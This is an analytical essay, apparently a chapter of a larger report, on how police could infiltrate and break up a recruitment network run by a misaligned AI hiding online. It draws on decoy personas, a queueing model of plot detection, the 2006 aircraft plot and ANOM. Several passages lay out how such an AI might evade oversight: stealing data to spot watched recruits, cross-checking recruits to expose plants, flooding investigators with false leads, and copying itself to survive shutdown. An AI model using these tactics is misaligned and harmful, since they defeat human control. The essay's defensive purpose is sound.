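Informants still have to report to someone, and the deaths in the cartel case show how dangerous this contact can be. Officers run the same risk, and their invented identities can also fail, so they are still more likely to be discovered overall. But discovery can be worse for an informant, because the recruiter already knows the informant's real name, home and family, while an officer can go back to a real name and another job.

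### When nobody asks for a face

Most of these problems matter less if the recruit is known only through an online account. In early 2026 an undercover US agent joined activists' encrypted Signal chats in Minnesota under the name "peanutbutterjelly", according to Biometric Update's *Court records detail Clearview AI's role in ICE protest surveillance*. A nickname like that doesn't need a passport or employer to support it. Agents in the same operation also attended meetings in person, where a nickname would have protected them less.

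Recruiters for sabotage have sometimes asked for slightly more. The one who wrote to the invented Estonian Valeri Ivanov wanted proof of identity, and the reporters had a fake scan for this. Most RentAHuman listings didn't require even proof of identity. An AI could ask for more, but this would put off some genuine recruits.

Generative AI makes it easier to fill in a persona's missing past, since it can produce posts and photographs. But it can't add today's posts to a copy of the internet saved five years ago, or make a stranger remember the persona from school. The most convincing histories will still be old ones, so agencies would have to start building identities years before they need them. AI makes this more practical because it could let one employee maintain many accounts at once. (The next section considers fictitious people run entirely by software.)

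### What could an AI in hiding reach?

Much of the literature on this problem is about spies abroad, whose opponent is a state with access to border records, phone data and city cameras. A misaligned AI would have no legal right to these and would have to rely on information that is public, for sale, badly protected or possible to steal.

Some public material is surprisingly rich. TRT World's *Face to badge* describes a website, built by an artist in Los Angeles, that matches a photograph against more than 9,000 official police headshots, which activists obtained through public records lawsuits. The site includes both current and retired officers. But few places release this much. California's records law is unusually open, while Texas lets agencies withhold far more. An AI could also buy advertising data or profiles of people's spending, but it would need money and a seller willing to deal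 with it.

Private companies sometimes leave data unprotected. Researchers found that anyone online could access at least 60 AI-enabled street cameras without a password. The cameras, made by Flock Safety, which sells to police forces and schools, can pick out people and follow their movements. WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state* (2026) reports that viewers could watch live and download a month of recordings. But 60 cameras scattered across the United States are very unlikely to show a particular applicant meeting a particular officer, so the leak is more worrying as a sign of poor security than as a source for a recruiter.

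A capable AI could learn much more by stealing data. Landau describes how the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into databases of the US government's requests for communications data, which let Beijing learn which of its spies had been discovered. An AI that did something similar could learn which of its recruits the police were watching, and perhaps which ones were helping them. But it would risk drawing attention to itself, because breaking into a phone company gives investigators another trail to follow.

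More data would also bring more mistakes. Biometric Update reports that one of the Clearview searches for the Minnesota protester returned photographs of another man as possible matches, along with pictures of that man's wife and child. An AI recruiter that made this kind of error might reject a genuine recruit because he looked like a police officer. It could pay someone nearby to check doubtful matches in person, as Mulligan suggests a surveillance system might do, but that person could also be a plant.

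The recruiter can keep an applicant's photograph and search again whenever another database leaks, so an officer who passes in March might fail in September, after the AI has already given them work. But police operating in their own country have an advantage that spies abroad usually lack, because their government issues the passports and driving licences and controls many of the records behind them. The government has much less control over what an officer's old classmates have posted.

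## Can defenders field automated decoys in large numbers?

An undercover officer can keep up only a few conversations at a time, but defenders could run hundreds of decoy personas at once. A decoy persona is a fictitious online person operated by software to attract and engage recruiters or offenders. Chatbots can already hold these conversations, although there is little public evidence that the conversations lead to arrests. A recruiter could expose most decoys by asking them to run a physical errand.

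### Sweetie

In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's aid organisation, created a computer-animated ten-year-old Filipina called Sweetie to find adults who pay children for sex acts on webcam. The organisation's report *Webcam Child Sex Tourism* (2013) describes how four researchers posed as Filipino girls in 19 public chat rooms for ten weeks. In that time, 20,172 people from 71 countries solicited them.

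The researchers identified just over 1,000 of these people (about 5%), mostly from social media, and gave the footage to the police. Bulatlat's *‘Sweetie’ project highlights need for effective measures vs. child pornography* (2013) lists 254 in the United States, 110 in Britain and 103 in India. So offenders were easy to attract but much harder to identify.

People typed Sweetie's messages, according to the charity's own report, although Sweetie is often remembered as a chatbot and Universiteit Leiden's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) mentions 15 chatbots. A later version, which Corrales calls a chat robot, was automated.

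### Personas for sale to the police

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police forces a product called Overwatch, which uses language models to run decoy personas. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes some of them, drawing on documents that the news site 404 Media obtained through public records requests. One persona, Jason, is a shy 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent. Another is a 25-year-old woman in Michigan with Yemeni parents, who knows the right dialect of Arabic and can use Signal. The targets include human traffickers and drug dealers, but also "college protestors" and "radicalized political activists".

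Police departments near the Mexican border have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch. Pinal County, Arizona, bought a package with up to 50 personas, according to Liberty Nation. After six months, the county's sheriff said it had led to no arrests, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. The company's claims are the only source for what the personas can do, and it wouldn't say which police forces use them or how many arrests they have led to.

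In at least one arrest, police used AI to make the decoy's picture but not to write its messages. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, October 2026) reported that a school maintenance worker had tried to meet an "AI persona" he believed was a 15-year-old boy. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) summarises the same report and explains that an officer in Livonia, Michigan, wrote the boy's messages. According to the police affidavit, AI generated the boy's photograph, and the officer used Clearview AI's face recognition to identify the suspect. Police in Connecticut use AI to help undercover officers pass as minors, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026).

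### Chatbots that talk to scammers

Researchers have tested decoys more carefully against online scammers. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system called CHATTERBOX with 37 invented victims, each with a fixed biography and a set of artificial selfies. The system gave the personas accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, had them like and repost popular material, and waited for scammers to write. It also gave the language model each persona's local time, because early versions had wished people good morning in the evening.

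Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. The longest conversation had 487 messages. At peak usage, the language model cost about $2 a day.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studies a system that emailed scammers to try to get details of the accounts where they wanted to be paid. The lead researcher works for a company, Cybera Global. The platform's administrators supplied the data under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

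| | Spokoyny and colleagues | Siadati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Social media and WhatsApp | Email |
| Duration | 7 weeks | 5 months |
| Scammers | 568 engaged, after they made contact | 2,638 approached, of whom 1,285 replied |
| Average conversation | 44.3 messages over 7.8 days | 13.4 messages over 10.6 days |
| Information obtained | Links, payment accounts or other traces in 16.9% of conversations | Account details from 466 scammers (17.7% of those approached) |
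| Human supervision | Approval of the first ten exchanges, then regular checks | Review of every message |
| How often scammers recognised the decoy | Not measured | Not measured |

The email study's headline success rate of about 32% excludes scammers who never replied. It also doesn't match the study's own counts, since 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. The 17.7% rate, which includes scammers who never replied, is more useful to anyone deciding whether to run such a system. That rate hardly changed when human operators could edit the messages.

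For infiltration, it matters more that CHATTERBOX doesn't report how often scammers recognized the decoys. Its averages cover only conversations with at least ten turns, so they leave out any scammer who noticed something odd at the start and stopped writing. In most of the conversations, scammers asked questions that tested whether the persona was real, and in 20.1% they asked for a selfie. The system sent one in slightly under half of those cases. It couldn't produce audio or video.

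A commercial deception better shows the possible scale. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used its Claude models to run more than 4,700 personas on dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, according to Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people*. Anthropic says users couldn't tell the personas from people. But the apps tracked users who had become suspicious, so the deception didn't always work. The studio paid real people to join live video calls, which the personas couldn't do convincingly.

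### If 950 of 1,000 applicants are decoys

Suppose an AI recruiter receives 1,000 applications, and 950 of them come from decoys. It screens them with a test that is 74.4% accurate for both groups, like the trained lie-detecting programs in an earlier section. The AI accepts about 243 decoys (950 × 0.256) and about 37 genuine applicants (50 × 0.744), so decoys make up about 87% of the 280 it accepts. To get 20 genuine recruits, it would have to take on about 150 applicants.

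More interviews would help screen out decoys only if their errors were different. A test of this accuracy divides the ratio of decoys to genuine applicants by about 2.9 (0.744 ÷ 0.256), so one test reduces it from 19:1 to about 6.5:1. After three independent tests, 16 decoys and 21 genuine applicants would remain, but interviews by copies of one model wouldn't be independent.

The 74.4% figure comes from research on lies, and recognising a chatbot is a different task. That task may be easier when hundreds of chatbots come from the same system. In the email study, the decoys repeated phrases such as "let me know where to send the money" across many conversations with little variation. A recruiter that compared its applicants could notice this repetition, which a scammer reading one conversation would miss.

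Decoys also need accounts, which are harder to supply than conversation. CHATTERBOX had a separate internet address for each persona but only eight WhatsApp accounts for its 37 personas, because phones and SIM cards were expensive and awkward to manage. The median listing on RentAHuman in February 2026 drew 29 applications. If all 29 were genuine, defenders would need 551 decoys to make up 95% of the applicants for that one listing. The marketplace could create these accounts, but a marketplace willing to help could also hand over the recruiter's records.

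If a flood did succeed, an AI that divided a plan into ten errands and gave each to a different recruit from this pool would, on average, send eight or nine of the errands to the authorities. The decoys would not keep the AI too busy to recruit other people, though. As aicentral's *A.I.P.D* describes, the phone company O2 has a chatbot called dAIsy that poses as an elderly woman and keeps scammers on the line with stories about her cat. That works because a human scammer can take only one call at a time. An AI recruiter could hold thousands of conversations at once, so decoys would hurt it mainly by failing to do jobs and by revealing what the jobs were.

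### Asking for an errand

An AI in hiding would hire people mostly for things software can't do, so failing to do the work would expose an automated decoy. The AI's obvious response would be to give everyone a small, harmless errand first and save the important jobs for those who completed it.

The AI would need to choose the errand carefully. A photograph of a shop is weak evidence that a worker is real, since defenders could generate one. Comparing several workers' answers could mislead the AI, because decoys could outnumber the genuine workers. It would be safer to require a physical delivery, such as an object posted to a particular address, though the AI would then need someone it trusted there.

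The errand would also screen out some genuine recruits, because they would live too far away, lose interest or find the request strange. Suppose 40% of genuine applicants complete it (another invented figure). If the AI interviews everyone first, about 15 genuine recruits remain (40% of 37). If it skips the interviews, 20 remain (40% of 50). At $25 each, those 20 errands would cost $500, and decoys would earn nothing because they couldn't finish the job. That is a small sum, but the AI would also lose 30 of its 50 genuine applicants and some time. If it needed a job done that evening, it might have to risk hiring decoys.

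The AI could ask for proof of identity instead. Nearly a third of the listings in the May data already did, so many workers must be used to it, though people asked to do something illegal would surely be more reluctant to give their names. A scanned document would be a weak test, because a government can issue passports in false names. A live video call would be a stronger one, and some human recruiters already want one. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write consulting offers to American officials and steer them towards video calls.

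Defenders could do what the dating apps did and use people where software fails. If each errand takes an hour, one officer could do the errands for all 243 decoys that passed the interview in about 30 working days, and 30 officers could do them in about a day. A national police force might do that for one dangerous network, but not for every suspicious listing. Errands protect the AI from automated decoys but not from an ordinary undercover officer, who could do the errand in person.

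Decoys would be least useful where the AI needs a particular kind of person, such as an employee with a badge to a certain building. Even then, a willing employer could publish the names of a few fictitious staff and wait to see who contacted them.

### What could go wrong

A decoy might encourage a crime that nobody would otherwise have committed. *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) warns that AI systems tend to flatter users and confirm what they already think. The warning is about police reports and case summaries, but the same habit could do more damage in a decoy that spent weeks agreeing with an angry man. If the state ran the decoy, the man might have an entrapment claim of the kind described earlier. Entrapment is less of a problem when a decoy applies to an AI recruiter, because courts can't try the AI, but a person may turn out to be behind the listing.

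Spokoyny and colleagues reduced this risk by having their personas never write first and stop writing when the other side did. The police could adopt both rules, although the first would prevent decoys from applying for jobs. Even in a famous case, accounts can differ on who made the first move. Terre des Hommes presents Sweetie's contacts as adults who were willing to pay children, while Inquirer's *'Virtual' 10-year-old Filipina snares 1,000 webcam sex tourists* describes the charity as "offering online sex".

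Innocent people would also meet the decoys. Mehta and Deshkumar judged only about a sixth of RentAHuman's February listings abusive, so flooding the whole site with decoys would mostly waste legitimate employers' time and bury real workers' applications. CHATTERBOX's staff could drop anyone who didn't behave like a scammer because they approved the first ten exchanges with each person. For 950 decoys, that would be 9,500 exchanges, or about four weeks' work for one person at a minute each. If the suspects are political, someone who talks to an invented protester may also be doing nothing illegal. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reports that a company was offering such personas to police departments across the United States in August 2026.

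Agencies could also end up investigating one another's decoys, as the FBI has sometimes investigated its own undercover staff online. Two chatbots could keep talking for weeks at almost no cost, while each agency thought it had found a promising suspect. How often this happens is unknown, but software is already helping on both sides. One scammer in the CHATTERBOX study sent the persona a sentence with a request to improve it, apparently meant for a language model. A shared register of decoys would prevent this confusion, but an AI that stole the register could reject every decoy on it.

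The law offers little protection against these mistakes. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* finds no consistent national framework in the United States. California and Utah regulate police reports written with AI, and more than a dozen states have laws on tools such as facial recognition and drones, but none of these rules covers undercover personas. In Sweetie's case, Leiden's lawyers concluded that whether the men had committed a crime depended on the country.

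Local oversight of Overwatch was weak too. When an elected supervisor in Pinal County asked how it worked, a senior officer told him the details were "essentially trade secrets". Criminal Legal News also asks whether detectives could leave messages out of the record. Courts could require police to keep every message a decoy sends or receives. Software could do this easily, and the record would show who first suggested the crime.

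## Once inside, should authorities watch, mislead or break up the network?

Authorities who have infiltrated a network must decide when to act on what they learn. Waiting may let them identify more members and gather better evidence for a trial, but it also gives the network time to attack, discover the infiltrator or destroy evidence. The benefit of waiting usually shrinks as fewer members remain to be found, while the risk grows as the plot nears completion.

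### Plots as customers in a queue

Watching also occupies people who could be looking for other plots. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) adapts a model of customers waiting for service. The customers are terror plots, and the staff are undercover agents, each of whom can be an officer, an informant or a small team. Unlike ordinary service staff, the agents have to find their customers first, and in the model any plot they don't find in time ends in an attack.

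The model uses these quantities (the letters here are not Kaplan's):

- a is the number of new plots per year.
- m is the rate at which undetected plots become attacks, so an average plot takes 1/m years to prepare.
- f is the number of agents.
- d is the rate at which one free agent detects any one plot.
- T is the average time, in years, between detecting a plot and stopping it.
- x is the number of undetected plots at any time, and y is the number of busy agents, one for each detected plot.

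Once the numbers stop changing, plots begin as fast as they end, so a = mx + y/T. Agents also become busy as fast as they become free, so dx(f − y) = y/T.

In Kaplan's example, 100 plots begin each year and take a year to prepare. There are 30 agents, d is 0.1, and agents watch each plot for three months. On average, 40 plots are undetected and 15 agents are busy at any time. Each busy agent stops four plots a year, so together they stop 60, and the other 40 become attacks. Solving the same equations for other values of T gives the following results.

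| Average time spent watching a plot | Busy agents | Attacks per year | Share of plots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 29 | 71% |
| 3 months | 15 | 40 | 60% |
| 6 months | 22 | 56 | 44% |
| 12 months | 26 | 74 | 26% |

Better detection could not make up for watching each plot for six months instead of three. Thirty agents who spend six months on each plot can finish at most 60 a year, and only if they find new plots instantly. The extra months would need to have some other benefit, such as leading one agent to several plots.

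The model leaves out this benefit. It also leaves out the main danger, because it assumes that the authorities always stop any plot they detect. The example's numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.

*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that the networks behind attacks in South East Asia and Madrid became more tightly connected as they prepared. This is one argument for waiting, since authorities could let members feel safe while they form more links, then expose as many of them as possible. But the last links form just before the attack, when waiting is most dangerous.

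### The 2006 aircraft plot

In the summer of 2006 a group of British men was preparing to carry bombs disguised as soft drinks onto at least seven flights from London to North America. *Police watched the plot unfold, then pounced* (Milmo, 2009) reports that MI5 had tried and failed to recruit one of the suspects as an informant. The authorities relied on surveillance instead, including a camera hidden in the flat where the men worked. On August 6 a plain-clothes officer watched the ringleader, Abdulla Ahmed Ali, look up flight times in an internet shop.

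This took more than 200 undercover officers, according to Milmo, or more than 800 surveillance officers, according to a book by former CIA analyst Aki Peritz, cited by Dawn. Even at the lower figure, Britain couldn't have watched every plot this closely. In 2008, The Christian Science Monitor's *Transatlantic bomb plot* reported that perhaps 30 plots were still active. At 200 officers each, watching them all would have taken 6,000 officers, and MI5 had only about 3,600 staff of any kind in 2010–11, according to Andrew's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat*.

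American officials wanted to make arrests sooner than the British did. NBC News' *Source* reported that British police wanted at least another week to gather evidence and were willing to let one suspect go ahead with a dry run. The White House denied any dispute, but another American official confirmed it. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, also hoped that such a large plot would lead to al-Qaeda's leaders, according to Defence Journal (2022).

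On August 9 Pakistan arrested Rashid Rauf, the plotters' contact there, which ended the argument. It is unclear who decided on the arrest. Defence Journal attributes the decision to President Bush and Vice President Cheney. But The Daily Beast's *How the CIA Helped Prevent the Next 9/11* reports that Bush had agreed to give Blair more time, and that the CIA told Pakistan to go ahead because it feared losing Rauf.

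Peter Clarke, who led the British police operation, later wrote that the suspects might have destroyed evidence or launched a desperate attack if they had heard about the arrest. Within hours of the arrest, someone connected to Rauf tried to contact them. Investigators took the message as a possible signal to go ahead with the attack, according to a New York Times report reproduced by OpEdNews (2006). Police arrested Ali and his quartermaster that evening.

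Officials have also disagreed about whether there was time to wait another week. One told NBC that an attack wasn't imminent, because the suspects had no tickets and some had no passports. A senior counter-terrorism source told Milmo that the suspects were within days of acting. The lack of passports supports the first view, but the lack of tickets is weak evidence, since people can buy a ticket the day before a flight.

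The early arrests may have weakened the case in court. The first jury convicted three men of plotting to kill but couldn't decide whether aircraft were the target. A second jury convicted the same three of the aircraft plot in 2009, after six more months of evidence. Andy Hayman, another senior police officer, complained that "jittery Americans" had almost spoiled the operation, according to *Did Cheney Undermine Case Against Airline Bombers* (Harper's, 2009). J.R. Seeger, a former CIA officer who reviewed Peritz's book in a CIA journal, thinks the book exaggerates the quarrel. He writes that police normally want to make arrests "just in time", while intelligence services want to disrupt the plot.

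After his arrest, Rauf escaped from custody and took part in further al-Qaeda plots against the West, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf*.

### The officer behind the Garland attackers

On May 3, 2015, Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside a contest for drawings of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. They wounded a guard before police killed them. An undercover FBI officer was in the car directly behind them, taking pictures, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *FBI, DOJ Argue for Dismissal of Suit About Garland, Texas Attack*.

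The officer had been messaging Simpson and wrote "Tear up Texas" to him after the contest was announced. Simpson replied that there was no need to be so direct. The Washington Free Beacon's *Undercover FBI Agent Surprised When Terror Attack Began in Garland, Texas* reports that the officer testified that the attack surprised him.

One explanation is that the officer was in contact with the attackers but had never infiltrated their plot. The Dallas Observer supports this, reporting from an FBI affidavit that Simpson wrote under the name "juba1911" and that the FBI learned the account was his only after the attack. The explanation is incomplete, because the FBI had been monitoring Simpson for years and the officer still ended up right behind him.

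Whatever the officer knew, the case contradicts Kaplan's assumption that authorities always stop a plot they have detected. If each month of watching carried a 2% chance of losing control of a plot (an invented figure), the risk would be about 6% over three months and 11% over six. Garland also suggests that authorities should give less weight to the fact that a plant hasn't heard of an attack, because a plant who has only exchanged messages with a suspect can't assure his superiors that nothing is about to happen.

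### The phones the FBI ran

The FBI watched much longer, and with far better results, when it controlled the network. It secretly ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, until June 2021. A copy of every message went to a server whose contents reached the FBI. Most of the figures below come from two U.S. Attorney's Office announcements, *FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* and *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* (February 2025).

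| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Phones sold | More than 12,000, to over 300 criminal groups |
| Messages collected | More than 27 million |
| Arrests by June 8, 2021 | 800, over 500 of them in the last two days |
| Arrests by February 2025 | About 1,200 |
| Threats to life acted on | More than 150 |

Police made nearly 300 of these arrests before the final two days, and the users kept sending messages. With thousands of phones in use, an arrest probably didn't reveal that the phones were the source, because a criminal could blame an informant, a rival or bad luck. The FBI had a similar advantage inside the ransomware gang Hive, but Stakeknife's handlers did not.

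Breaking up other networks also gave the FBI more criminals to watch on ANOM. Worried criminals moved to the platform, which the FBI controlled, after European police exposed the rival service EncroChat in July 2020 and again after the FBI shut down Sky Global in March 2021.

The number of threats is less certain than the number of arrests. In June 2021, Euronews' *Hundreds of criminals arrested after being tricked into using FBI-run message app* (2021) reported Europol's figure of more than 100 threats. Australian police said they had disrupted 20 threats to kill, according to NPR Illinois (2021). Some of the threats may have been empty, and nobody has published how many real ones the police missed.

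The evidence stayed useful after the phones stopped working. AAP's *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting* reported that 392 people had been charged in Australia. South Australian police arrested 55 more after the High Court upheld the use of the messages (Apostol, 2025, *55 New Arrests Made in Operation Ironside in AN0M App Sting*). Even so, 1,200 arrests for more than 12,000 phones is at most about one for every ten phones, so the police must have watched many drug deals that they never stopped.

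This is probably the best available answer to whether authorities should let a crime go ahead to protect a plant. They can often let a drug deal go ahead, because they can arrest the dealers later, but they can't undo a murder. If they let one person die today so that the plant can save ten others next year, the same argument will apply next year, and a plant whose warnings are never used saves nobody. The people who estimate the future benefit also tend to want to keep the plant in place. Authorities would do better to prepare innocent explanations in advance, so that they can act on a warning without revealing its source.

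### Why misleading is harder than watching

A single infiltrator can accurately report what the recruiter is asking for. Feeding the recruiter false information is much harder, because it can compare several people's answers.

Suppose an AI asks k recruits, chosen at random, whether a building is empty, and believes them only if they all agree. If a share p of its recruits are plants, the chance that all k are plants, and so can mislead it, is p^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 3, this is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the three is a plant is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a single plant can report that the AI is interested in the building.

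| Plant share, p | At least one of three is a plant (enough to watch) | All three are plants (needed to mislead) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 88% | 12.5% |
| 95% | More than 99.9% | 86% |

A failed lie can also expose the plant who told it. If p is 0.2 and every plant lies, a genuine recruit will contradict the lie in about 98% of the cases where at least one of the three is a plant. The AI wouldn't know at first who was lying, but it could send more people to find out. An AI that went by the majority would be easier to fool, because the lie would succeed about 10% of the time.

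The last row of the table resembles wartime France and, by some accounts, Cuba, where opponents controlled most or nearly all of the agents. Authorities without that much control could change the facts instead of the reports. If the police asked the owner to empty the building, every genuine recruit would confirm that it was empty. The French officer Ulysse did something similar when he gave an Islamic State commander the location of a real weapons cache with cameras around it.

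Authorities could also lie only about matters on which the AI has a single source. If the AI's only recruit inside a company is working with the police, k is 1, and nobody can contradict that recruit. But anything the AI can check itself, such as a webcam or an account balance, counts as another source the authorities would have to control.

Feeding the AI false information can also make the network harder to watch. If the AI caught one plant in a lie, it might stop giving instructions to everyone who joined around the same time. The authorities would then lose sight of the network over a deception that probably wouldn't have worked. Unless they control nearly all of the AI's sources, they should probably save false information for a moment when one false belief would make a large difference, such as delaying an attack by a day.

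### Why arrests would not stop an AI

In Kaplan's model, arrests have no effect on how many new plots begin. The agents in the example stop 60 plots a year, and another 100 begin the next year. This assumption is too pessimistic for most human groups, because arrests remove experienced members and may remove a leader. It fits an AI much better, since the AI would keep running after its recruits were arrested.

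Reducing the number of new plots would help more. If 50 plots began each year instead of 100, attacks in the example would fall by more than half, from 40 to about 16, because agents would have more time to look for the remaining plots. Finding every computer the AI runs on could reduce new plots to zero.

An AI could also waste the authorities' time with false leads. Kaplan illustrates the problem with suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007, when security forces stopped an average of 66 attacks a year and 19 succeeded. Kaplan assumes that there were 50 intelligence teams and that only 10% of the cases they closed were real. On those assumptions, about 37 teams would be following false leads at any time and only four would be watching real plots. Without the false leads, the share of attacks stopped in the model rises from 78% to about 95%. Both assumptions are guesses, but creating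 false leads would take an AI very little effort. It could post hundreds of suspicious errands that it didn't need done, and authorities who investigated every recruit would have few people left to investigate the errands that mattered.

The reasons for waiting would also be different. In 2006, British police wanted another week partly to collect evidence for a trial and partly to make sure they had found everyone. Authorities wouldn't need a conviction to switch off an AI, although police might need a court order, and any people who knowingly helped the AI could still face trial. Making sure they had found everyone would matter more, because the AI might have copied itself.

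Suppose there are five copies of the AI and the authorities have an 80% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, they would find all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If watching for longer raised the chance for each copy to 95%, they would find all five 77% of the time. Shutting down four would warn the fifth, much as Rauf's arrest might have warned the plotters in London, and the fifth could start recruiting again the same day. The authorities would need to act against every known copy at once. In ANOM's last two days, police in many countries deployed more than 9,000 officers in a coordinated operation. A company could unknowingly ruin such a plan if it noticed something odd and closed one of the AI's accounts.

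A plant might therefore be most useful if they keep doing harmless errands and getting paid. Login records for the account that sends the instructions might lead investigators to a computer, and each payment could lead them to whoever supplies the money. If the AI rents its computers, somebody has to pay for them, perhaps a recruit who opened an account in their own name. Finding that person could be more useful than arresting a hundred people who photograph buildings.

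Police could stop a dangerous errand in the meantime by having their infiltrator fail at it for some ordinary reason, such as a missed train. Strangers hired for $25 must often fail at errands. The excuse would fool an AI more easily than it would have fooled the IRA's security unit, which had few people to suspect.

Authorities can justify waiting only if they can see how close the danger is. MI5 had a camera in the flat where the bombers worked, but an infiltrator in an AI's network might see one errand in ten and know nothing about the other nine. If that errand suggested that people could die soon, the authorities would have to break up whatever parts of the network they could reach, even if some copies of the AI escaped.
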